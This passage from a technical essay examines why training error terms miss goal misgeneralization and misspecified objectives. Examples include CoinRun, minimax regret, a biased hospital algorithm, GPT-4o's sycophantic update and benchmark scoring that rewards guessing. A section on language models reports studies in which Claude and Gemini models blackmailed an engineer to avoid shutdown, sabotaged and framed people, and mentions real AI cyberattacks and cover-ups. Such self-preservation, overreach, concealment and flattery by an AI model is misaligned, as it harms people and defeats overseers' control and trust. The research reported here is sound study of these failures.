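For an agent, risk is the average reward it fails to collect. If the coin is at the end of every training level, the policies "go to the coin" and "go to the end" have the same risk on P. Approximation, estimation and optimization error can all be zero, and the failure appears only in the shift term, as it did for the shortcut that matched the label more often than the stable feature did.

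Now suppose the coin is somewhere else in 0.1% of training levels and in every level after deployment. Assume that both policies survive every level and that "go to the end" never hits the coin by accident.

| Policy | Average reward on P | Average reward on Q |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 10 | 10 |
| Go to the end | 9.99 | 0 |

An agent that ignores the coin loses 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 reward per episode in training, or less if it sometimes hits the coin by accident. Falling into a pit in one level out of 500 loses 0.02, so fixing the falls raises the average training reward at least twice as much as teaching the agent to seek the coin.

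The excess risk of "go to the end" on P is 0.01, and how it divides between estimation and optimization error depends on the training levels. With 1,000 levels, there is a 37% chance that the coin is at the end of every one. In that case, "go to the end" and "go to the coin" both minimize the empirical risk, so the split is arbitrary. If the coin is away from the end in at least one level, the empirical-risk minimizer goes to the coin there. Assuming it also does so on levels outside the training set, the whole 0.01 is optimization error. The shift term is 9.99 in both cases.

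A developer would have trouble noticing this in held-out scores. If two agents each die in 5% of levels, their rewards vary so much that a difference of 0.01 in average reward reaches two standard errors only after about 380,000 episodes per agent. The developer could find the problem by testing on a few levels with the coin in the middle.

An agent can also cause the shift. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, the agent collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the world without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes. The shift term treats Q as given, but here Q depends partly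 on how well the agent plays.

### Minimax regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that the coin example is an instance of a general problem with maximizing average reward. Their theorem assumes that rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and that training guarantees only an average reward within ε of the best. If the share α of training levels that separate the intended goal from a substitute is no larger than ε, some policy meets this guarantee on the training distribution P but pursues the substitute perfectly in deployment, at the expense of the intended goal. The theorem does not establish how likely training is to produce such a policy, which depends on the inductive bias.

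Their alternative is based on regret. An agent's regret in a level is the highest average reward that any policy could earn there minus what the agent earns. For the policy "go to the end", regret works out as follows:

| Level | Best possible reward | Reward earned | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Coin elsewhere | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Coin out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose highest regret on any level is as low as possible, as if an opponent chose the level. The policy "go to the end" has an average regret of 0.01 on P, but its highest regret is 10, however rare the levels with a misplaced coin are. The last row shows why the method doesn't maximize the lowest reward instead. Every policy gets zero reward when the coin is out of reach, so an opponent minimizing reward could choose that level forever, and the agent would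 learn nothing.

If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level. Deployment is some mixture of those levels, so the average regret there is also at most ε. With a tolerance of 0.01, an agent trained on average reward can ignore the coin, but one trained on minimax regret has an average regret of at most 0.01 per episode, even if the coin is never at the end in deployment. When the agent can't see everything relevant, some regret may be unavoidable and the guarantee is weaker.

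Minimax regret drops the fourth assumption of the classical scheme, that only average risk matters. Group-robust training also dropped this assumption to address shortcuts, but someone usually had to label the groups. Minimax regret can be used without knowing the substitute goal in advance.

#### Experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small maze games, varying the share of separating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Under ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed distribution, agents learned the wrong goal until separating levels made up about 10% of all levels in two of the games and about 1% in the third. So the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule.

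The researchers compared ordinary training with two methods that approximate minimax regret. One keeps a collection of levels with high estimated regret and trains on those more often. The other, ACCEL, also makes random edits to the levels in its collection. In the game with cheese in a corner, both methods taught the right goal when 1% of levels were separating levels, while ordinary training failed. ACCEL succeeded in all three games even when only 1 in 100,000 levels was a separating level, but only when the researchers gave it the exact regret, which they found by solving every maze with a separate algorithm.

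Outside toy problems, the highest possible reward is usually unknown, so the practical version of the method replaces it with the highest reward the agent has earned in that level. In the game with keys and chests, the agent rarely did well by chance in levels with few chests, so estimated regret was low in those levels even though true regret was high. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

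The guarantee covers only levels that the opponent can choose. When no training level separated the two goals, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create levels that did. The theory also assumes that the reward is correct in rare situations, where developers may have thought about it least.

### Are the three errors inner misalignment?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that, contrary to common belief, a trained model does not actually optimize the objective its developers specified, because approximation, estimation and optimization error are never all zero in practice. They identify the resulting gap with what alignment researchers call inner misalignment.

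Shah and colleagues treat goal misgeneralization as inner misalignment, a term researchers often use for a mismatch between the objective that developers specified and the one that best describes the model's behavior. Outer misalignment is a mismatch between what developers want and what they specified. Some researchers use "inner misalignment" more narrowly, for a network that has learned to search for actions that serve an explicit objective of its own, but goal misgeneralization doesn't require this.

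Maier and colleagues define all three terms by population risk and mistakenly state that none can be negative, so that any nonzero term proves that the model is not optimal. Optimization error can be negative, as it was for the early-stopped spam filter. If the approximation error is zero, the estimation error is 4 points and the optimization error is −4 points, the model is optimal despite two nonzero terms. The errors are very unlikely to cancel exactly, so the paper's conclusion about real models still holds.

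When the population is defined as the distribution of situations after deployment, the shift between training and deployment counts as part of the estimation error. However, training on a million more CoinRun levels with the coin at the end would not reduce that part of the error.

The most serious problem is that risk is a single number, which can be the same for an incompetent agent and one that competently pursues a wrong goal. In a level with the coin in the middle, for example, one agent might get stuck at the first obstacle while another clears every obstacle and runs past the coin. Both earn 0 points, so if all deployment levels are like this, they have the same excess risk and can have the same three error terms. If the whole gap is called inner misalignment, the term covers both agents, as well as every image classifier that mislabels a photograph. Maier and colleagues accept that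 it covers such classifiers, since misclassified images are one of their own examples.

There is a good argument that wrong goals come from estimation error. On this view, approximation and optimization error keep a model from reaching the optimum but leave the objective unchanged, while learning from an imperfect sample changes the objective itself. Far more functions fit the training data than are optimal in deployment, and the inductive bias determines which of the fitting functions training returns. Approximation and optimization error only help to show that training does not guarantee an optimal model.

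This describes CoinRun well when the coin is always at the end of the level. But the explanation depends on tied functions and inductive bias, which none of the three terms measures. The example in which 0.1% of training levels separate the coin from the end also contradicts the division of labor. There, the training objective favors the coin, and the agent misses it because of an optimization error of 0.01.

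Maier and colleagues want to limit how strongly developers optimize general-purpose AI, for example by stopping training early or using smaller networks. Their argument also depends on wrongly specified objectives, where such a limit may make more sense. In the coin example, stopping early would give up the last 0.01 of reward without correcting the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that much longer ordinary training made agents slightly more robust in one of their games, which is weak evidence against stopping early as a remedy.

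### What carries over in language models

Developers train language models to behave well in some situations and hope that this good behavior carries over to others. Anthropic found that it did not always do so in fictional dilemmas where its Claude 4 models could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations. Training might have accidentally rewarded the bad behavior, it might have spread from training on other tasks, or the safety training might have had gaps.

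The researchers now think that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible for the model's misbehavior in the dilemmas. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, while in the dilemmas the model acted on its own and used software tools. They suggest that in unfamiliar situations a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, where many stories about AI depict it misbehaving.

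They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different datasets and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

| Added training data | Size (tokens) | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind, with reasoning about values and ethics | 30 million | 3% |
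| A larger set of that kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because the failure rate fell by only a third, even though the AI was trained on thousands of examples that closely resembled the test and showed it behaving well. In CoinRun, making 2% of the levels random had been enough for a large improvement. The advice data looked much less like the test, but it worked as well as 28 times as much of the more similar data. The quality of the answers was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote them to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the failure rate rose to 19%.

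The advice data also led to better behavior in a broader audit than either of the larger datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained on dilemmas resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone on that test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. A low score on the test therefore did not reliably predict good behavior elsewhere.

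#### Wrong goals or narrow habits?

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Such a superficial change should make little difference if a stable wrong goal, such as self-preservation, caused the misbehavior. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat training, and behavior in the dilemmas improved faster even though the tools were of no use for the tasks. Both results suggest that good behavior had become tied to features of the training chats, much as a shortcut ties a label to the background of a photograph.

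The goal in these scenarios also often came from the prompt. In one example, the instructions gave the AI the goal of serving American interests, and it reasoned that being shut down would prevent this. The AI was pursuing the goal it had been given, but the limit on acceptable means did not carry over from training, so "narrow habits" describes these results better than "wrong goal".

Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. The model had learned by imitating answers from a "teacher" model, and they traced the blackmail largely to that teacher. Replacing the teacher's answers to a small set of prompts with a different teacher's answers removed the behavior, but leaving those prompts out of the training data did not. The behavior seems to have spread through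 many examples that looked harmless, and the researchers don't know which features of the data transmitted it.

Learned behavior can, however, spread far beyond the training data. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups goal misgeneralization with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow topic, such as harmful advice, makes a language model misbehave much more broadly. An important difference is that goal misgeneralization occurs despite correct feedback, whereas a model trained on harmful advice has learned from bad examples.

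Good behavior can generalize too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, which may have ruled out fixes that suited only one. Researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures.

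Kutasov and colleagues tested fictional situations, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have also directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigations of such incidents often depend on what was happening inside the model when it acted. The definitions of Langosco and colleagues and of Shah and colleagues aren't enough to determine this, because they are based on behavior alone. A wrong goal and a collection of habits can produce the same behavior until someone finds a situation where they lead to different actions.

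## Wrong objectives: when the best solution is the failure

An agent that runs past the coin has learned a wrong goal from a correct reward. Sometimes the objective is misspecified, meaning that the reward, label or loss is itself wrong, and a model that learns it perfectly does something its developers did not want.

Excess risk can't reveal this, because it compares the trained model with the Bayes predictor for the stated loss and the recorded labels. Let W(f) be the risk of f according to the labels people actually want. Then

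W(trained) − W(best possible) = [W(trained) − W(Bayes)] + [W(Bayes) − W(best possible)]

where "Bayes" is still the Bayes predictor for the recorded labels. The right-hand bracket, the objective gap, depends on the choice of label and loss but not on the trained model. Suppose the newsletter that annotators mark as spam and readers want makes up 10% of email. The Bayes predictor gets 2% of email wrong by the annotators' labels and 12% wrong by the readers' wishes, while the best filter for the readers gets 2% wrong. The objective gap is 10 points, even if approximation, estimation and optimization error are all zero.

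A developer can detect an ordinary shift by labeling some email from deployment, but this would miss the failure here. If the same annotators label the new email by the same rules, the measured error stays at 2%. One could still call the failure an outcome shift, with the readers' wishes as the correct outputs in Q.

### Predicting cost instead of need

Many US health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used, deployed product, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected anyone with a risk score above the 97th percentile.

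At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the line with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software accurately predicted the next year's medical spending for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understates how sick Black patients are. The researchers suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including barriers to getting care, discrimination and distrust of doctors. The software did not use race as an input,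 so removing race could not have fixed the problem.

The best evidence that the label was at fault comes from an experiment in which Obermeyer and colleagues trained new predictors in the same way and changed only what they predicted. These are the results for the patients each one placed in the top 3%:

| Predicted outcome | Share of these patients who are Black | Share of all costs they account for |
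|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Number of chronic conditions that flare up | 26.7% | 12.1% |

The second predictor is worse when judged by cost. This explanation does not involve deep learning. A simple regression fitted to the same costs would have the same problem, and so would a deep network that predicted them perfectly.

Doctors reviewed patients above the 55th percentile before enrolling them, but their review corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Picking the patients with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. According to Chicago Booth Review, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that combined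 predictions of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

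OpenAI explained the failure in more detail a few days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). After pretraining, the company trains its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

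Suppose, for illustration, that the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w, the honest answer's total is 0.8 + 0.5w and the flattering one's is 0.6 + 0.9w. The honest answer scores higher when w is below 0.5, and the flattering one when w is above it. A modest change in the weights can therefore change which answer training rewards more. OpenAI published neither the weights it gave its reward signals nor an experiment that separated the effects of the changes, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

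OpenAI's offline evaluations before release looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give some users the new model and compare the results, users seemed to like it. This was predictable because the tests relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings as the new reward. A held-out test set can't expose a shortcut because it shares the training distribution, and the A/B tests had a similar weakness because they shared part of the training objective. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user data.

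OpenAI's first explanation was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company has since said that problems with a model's behavior can block a release even when the metrics look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model first.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model with "different goals than they want for it". He pointed out that the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the model did roughly what the combined reward favored, so the fault was in the training objective rather than the Model Spec. That would not be goal misgeneralization, although Adler's description sounds like it.

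### Scoring that rewards guessing

A wrong objective can also cause failures when developers are choosing between models rather than training them. Pretraining leaves a model uncertain about many facts, and Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring benchmarks discourages answers that express this uncertainty.

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.4 points on average, and "I don't know" earns 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never optimal under such scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Abstaining on this question gives an expected error 40 percentage points higher than guessing, and that difference counts as excess risk even when "I don't know" is the honest answer.

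They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. For the guess at 40% confidence, this gives:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score of the guess |
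|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.0 |

The September 2025 text gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which the 2026 version corrects to 3. With a penalty of 2, guessing would raise the expected score at any confidence above 67%.

A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how much the scoring can matter. Kalai and colleagues gave both the SimpleQA questions, first without mentioning the scoring and then with an instruction to make a best guess:

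| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When given only the question, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives almost four times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of one point per error, o4-mini would score −56 points per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5. When both models are told that wrong answers aren't penalized, GPT-5-mini has slightly higher accuracy. Its lower accuracy in the first test therefore came from leaving more questions unanswered, not from a lack of knowledge. OpenAI still released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini, so accuracy on such tests evidently doesn't decide every release.

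Announcing the penalty also changes which methods look worthwhile. Without an announced penalty, Kalai and colleagues' consistency check lowered the accuracy of all four leading models. With an announced penalty of 1, the check raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55. But the models were still overconfident when the penalty was announced. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, which makes a test without one more realistic.

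Evaluations have changed only a little. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gave any credit for "I don't know", and even its scale could rank that answer below one with factual errors. In their 2026 article, they still describe right-or-wrong scoring as the norm, although much of the review rests on leaderboards they consulted in June 2025. They also mention a newer "net score", from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, that subtracts a point for each error. Another test, AA-Omniscience, reports hallucinations separately from accuracy. A table on the website Live in the Future lists GPT-5.5 with an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%, which means that when it didn't get a question right, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

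### When smaller errors make things worse

Reducing approximation, estimation or optimization error usually brings a model closer to the best predictor for the stated objective. If that predictor does the wrong thing, getting closer to it can be harmful.

Adding an input can make a model better at predicting its target but worse for its intended purpose. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, study models that predict arrest as a stand-in for crime. They show that developers should leave out an input if, given the other inputs, it is correlated with arrest in one direction and with crime in the other. Suppose 10% of people in a heavily policed neighborhood commit crimes and half of those are arrested, while elsewhere 12% commit crimes and a quarter are arrested. The arrest rates are then 5% and 3%. Without neighborhood as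 an input, a model scores people in both areas alike. Adding it improves the arrest predictions, but the model then gives higher risk scores to people in the heavily policed neighborhood, who are less likely to commit crimes.

More data can also cause failures when the objective is wrong. Suppose annotators label a newsletter as spam, but some readers want it. A spam filter trained on a few hundred emails may not learn this pattern and may deliver the newsletter to those readers, while one trained on a million emails learns to delete it.

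The clearest evidence concerns optimization. Suppose a developer uses a reward model to choose among a chatbot's answers. Of these, 10% are good and score 1, and 0.1% are worthless but happen to score 2. The rest are worthless and score 0. The reward model is wrong about only one answer in a thousand. If the developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the results are:

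| Answers generated | Average score | Chance that the chosen answer is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.67 | 65% |
| 100 | 1.10 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | under 0.01% |

The score keeps rising, but beyond some point the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimization.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in the laboratory. They let one large reward model stand in for human judgment and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they selected more strongly for the imitations' scores, the large model's score first rose and then fell. For this kind of selection, the curve had roughly the form

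d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the chatbot's ordinary ones, and α and β are fitted constants. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at d = α/β. Larger imitations and more training data made the decline milder. Eisenstein and colleagues' assistant, which learned to write half its answers as lists, is a less artificial example.

Stopping early can therefore help here, though it could not help the agent that ignored the coin. But stronger optimization of an imperfect objective often improves results for quite a while, as in the first rows of the table, so a small optimization error is not harmful in itself.

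### Is it a management error?

One might object that none of this concerns learning theory, which explains how well a model meets an objective, and that a bad objective is the mistake of the managers who chose it. The decision to release GPT-4o despite the testers' doubts fits this description well.

The choice of cost as a label fits the objection less well, because data scientists have technical reasons to make it. Obermeyer told Scientific American (*Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*) that cost is an efficient summary of a patient's needs, appears in many datasets and needs no cleaning. The Society of Actuaries even used cost prediction to measure accuracy when it compared ten of the most widely used algorithms. Since reducing cost was also one of the program's aims, the label was not obviously wrong. The researchers found the problem with an ordinary statistical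 check of whether the scores were calibrated for a second outcome, health. So the objection is right that approximation, estimation and optimization error can't reveal a bad objective, but data scientists have other ways to find one.

The theory already covers one kind of imperfect objective, the surrogate loss. Developers routinely train on a surrogate, such as the logistic loss, in place of the error rate. In 2006, Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe proved for a broad family of surrogates that as the excess risk on the surrogate goes to zero, so does the excess error rate. This works because both losses use the same labels and favor the same decisions, and no such theorem connects cost to health.

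The argument is stronger for learned reward models. A reward model is a trained predictor with its own approximation, estimation and optimization error, so what looks like a misspecified objective for the chatbot may be ordinary learning error in the reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, all of the error was learning error because the large model was correct by definition, and more data helped, as expected.

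Approximation, estimation and optimization error leave out two problems. The first is that the reward model's error terms are averages over the answers it was trained on, while optimizing against the reward model selects the rare answers it misjudges. In the table, its error rate is 0.1% on the chatbot's ordinary answers and nearly 100% on the answers chosen from 10,000. This difference is a shift term, and the optimization causes the shift. The second problem is the human feedback used to train the reward model. OpenAI found that thumbs-up ratings can favor agreeable answers, so a reward model that predicted those ratings perfectly would still score flattery higher, even though it had no excess risk.

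## Whether the error terms lead engineers to the right fix

Engineers usually can't measure approximation, estimation and optimization error separately, so they need a simpler scheme based on the same idea. Andrew Ng's *Machine Learning Yearning* (2022), a draft handbook for people who build machine learning systems, describes a well-known version.

### Ng's four error rates

Ng compares error rates that a team can measure. Suppose a team trains a network to find cats in photographs from the web, then uses it on pictures that people take with their phones:

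| Who classifies what | Error rate | Gap to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| People, web photographs | 1% | |
| Network, its training examples | 2% | 1 point: avoidable bias |
| Network, new web photographs | 3% | 1 point: variance |
| Network, phone photographs | 12% | 9 points: data mismatch |

Human error serves as an estimate of the Bayes risk. Ng recommends a larger network, better input features or less regularization for avoidable bias, and more data or more regularization for variance. The largest gap here is the data mismatch, so the team should look for training pictures that resemble phone photographs.

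Ng would go through about 100 of the mistakes by hand to find out which pictures the team needs. If a speech recognizer fails mainly on recordings from cars, and its training recordings come from quiet rooms, the team can collect speech from cars or add car noise to the old recordings. But if the team repeats one hour of car noise across 1,000 hours of speech, the network may learn to cope only with that hour, and people listening to the recordings can't hear the problem. Ng says there are "no guarantees" that a team can fix a mismatch.

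Ng acknowledges that these definitions differ from the statisticians'. Avoidable bias is the training error minus the Bayes risk, and variance is the generalization gap. They sum to the excess risk on P but split it differently from the exact terms. The early-stopped spam filter had a training error of 2%, an error rate of 6% on P and a Bayes error of 2%, so Ng's method gives zero avoidable bias and 4 points of variance. The exact terms were 1 point of approximation error, 4 points of estimation error and −1 point of optimization error. Both total 4 points, but Ng's terms don't show that the model class is slightly too limited. Ng's data mismatch is the same as the shift term.

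The diagnosis also depends on whose error rate represents human performance. In one of Ng's examples, a junior doctor misreads 10% of medical images and a team of doctors misreads 2%. If a network misreads 10% of its training images and 12% of new ones, it has no avoidable bias compared with the junior doctor, so engineers would collect more data. But it has 8 points of avoidable bias compared with the team of doctors, so engineers would train a larger network instead. Ng would use the 2%, because the Bayes risk can't be higher than an error rate that somebody has achieved.

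The four error rates can't distinguish weak optimization from a wrong objective, but Ng has another test for that. The engineer takes an output known to be better than the model's and scores both with the objective. If the better output scores higher, the objective ranks the two correctly and the algorithm failed to find it. Otherwise, the objective is wrong.

This test correctly identifies the label as the problem in the hospital software that predicted cost, because a list of the sickest patients scores worse as a prediction of cost than a list of the most expensive ones. It is less helpful for the agent that ran past the coin. A person who fetches the coin earns 10 points and the agent earns none, so the test correctly rules out the reward as the cause and points to the learning algorithm. An engineer might then spend months on a better optimizer, although moving the coin in 2% of the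 training levels was enough to make the failure much rarer.

### What the four numbers leave out

Three of the failures described earlier can occur even when all four error rates are low. For example, the deployment-type sample may contain the same shortcut as the training data, such as chest tubes in patients with a collapsed lung.

The annotators may also all make the same mistake. The human error rate and the network's three error rates are measured against the same labels, so if the annotators and the network all mark the newsletter as spam, the mistake doesn't appear in any of the four rates.

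The measured errors also come from a single trained model. Changing only the seed moved the speech recognizer's error rate on volunteers' recordings by more than 8 points, so part of a 9-point mismatch could come from an unlucky seed. A team that already has labeled examples from deployment can check this by retraining a few times with different seeds before paying for new data.

The following table lists the main failures and their remedies. "None" in the second column means that approximation, estimation and optimization error can all be zero when the failure occurs.

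| Failure | Term that registers it | Test that reveals it | Remedy the three terms suggest | Remedy with experimental support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot invents a rare fact | Mostly estimation error | Ask twice and compare the answers | More text containing such facts | Reply "I don't know" when the answers differ |
| Transformer can't learn parity | Optimization error | Train on every string of a given length | Better optimizer, longer training | Train on the intermediate steps |
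| Employment model fails in another state | None; only the added shift term | Label a sample from the new state | None | Add the missing variable, education |
| Classifier relies on a shortcut | None, if the shortcut is the best rule on P | Change the suspected cue and nothing else | None | Edit the cue in training images; retrain the last layer on balanced data |
| Equally accurate models behave differently | None | Stress-test several retrained models | None | Add constraints from experts |
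| Agent runs past the coin | None, or a tiny optimization error | Move the coin | None, or longer training | Move the coin in some training levels; train for minimax regret |
| Software selects costly patients instead of sick ones | None | Compare its scores with patients' health | None | Predict health |

The three terms do poorly at identifying the right fix in these cases, partly because of how the cases were chosen. Researchers write papers about surprising failures, and few would publish one reporting that a model with too little data improved with more. The table therefore can't show how often the classical remedies work in everyday engineering. Cases where a classical remedy makes a model worse are more worrying.

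### When a larger network makes things worse

Ng's first remedy for a high training error is a larger network, which he thinks is unlikely to do much harm if it is well regularized. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested larger models in the laboratory on two tasks with a known shortcut. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the model has to tell blond hair from other colors, and few of the blond people are men. In Waterbirds, the background usually matches the type of bird. The researchers weighted the rare groups more heavily in training so that every group counted equally.

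| Task and model | Worst-group error, training | Worst-group error, new images |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, networks that fit every example | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, models that fit every example | 0% | at least 42.4% |

An engineer who saw the narrow network misclassify 12.4% of the training images in its worst group would conclude that the network was too small. But enlarging it more than doubled the error on new images from that group. Average test error, the usual score, fell at the same time, so the change would have looked like a success.

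A small model can't memorize the exceptions, so the extra weight forces it to learn a rule that works for them. A large model can memorize them and follow the shortcut everywhere else, as the max-margin classifier did in the earlier example with private features. In simulated data, the harm disappeared when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the shortcut with noise or made the groups the same size. Stronger regularization lowered the worst-group error of large models, which supports Ng's proviso, but it also raised their average error.

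Without the extra weight, models of every size did badly on the worst group. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) studied this ordinary training with more architectures and datasets, and found that larger networks did not hurt worst-group performance. On Waterbirds, a pretrained network with 152 layers had about 18% less worst-group error than one with 18 layers. On CelebA, size hardly mattered even with pretraining. Networks trained from scratch gained nothing from being larger on any task.

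Whether a larger model helps can depend on how the classes are balanced during fine-tuning. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million weights. With a suitable balancing method, larger models improved worst-group accuracy by up to 12 points when they fit the training data perfectly, and by up to 40 points when they didn't. With an unsuitable method or no balancing, increasing model size had no effect or did harm.

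Choosing how to balance the classes is hard. Showing the network the smaller class more often, or giving that class more weight, led to a collapse in worst-group accuracy during long training on CelebA and on a dataset of online comments. Discarding examples from the larger class worked on CelebA but failed on Waterbirds, where it removed some of the few landbirds photographed over water.

The largest comparison is recent. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that match images with text descriptions, with 63 million to 3.6 billion weights. None had any training on the test tasks. UrbanCars, the hardest benchmark, has two shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers also made 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size:

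| Benchmark | Correlation between size and score | Average effect of a larger model | Comparisons in which the larger model did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, average accuracy | 0.68 | +2.6 points | at most 1 of 26 |
| CelebA, worst-group accuracy | 0.48 | −0.6 points | 16 of 26 |
| UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy | 0.05 | −4.2 points | 13 of 26 |

On UrbanCars, a larger model was about as likely to help as to hurt, so Sagawa and colleagues' result is not a general law. But larger models, even pretrained ones, are not a reliable remedy for shortcuts. Newer models that can answer questions about images also rely on them. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of these models on 124 spurious patterns and found that even the best often relied on the patterns. Fine-tuning on artificial examples helped with patterns the models hadn't seen, but somewhat reduced overall performance.

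### When more data of the same kind does not help

Sagawa and colleagues also got better results by discarding data. When they cut the large groups down to the size of the small ones, a large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it, both on average and on the worst group. With so few examples from the large groups, relying on the shortcut no longer did much to reduce how much the model had to memorize.

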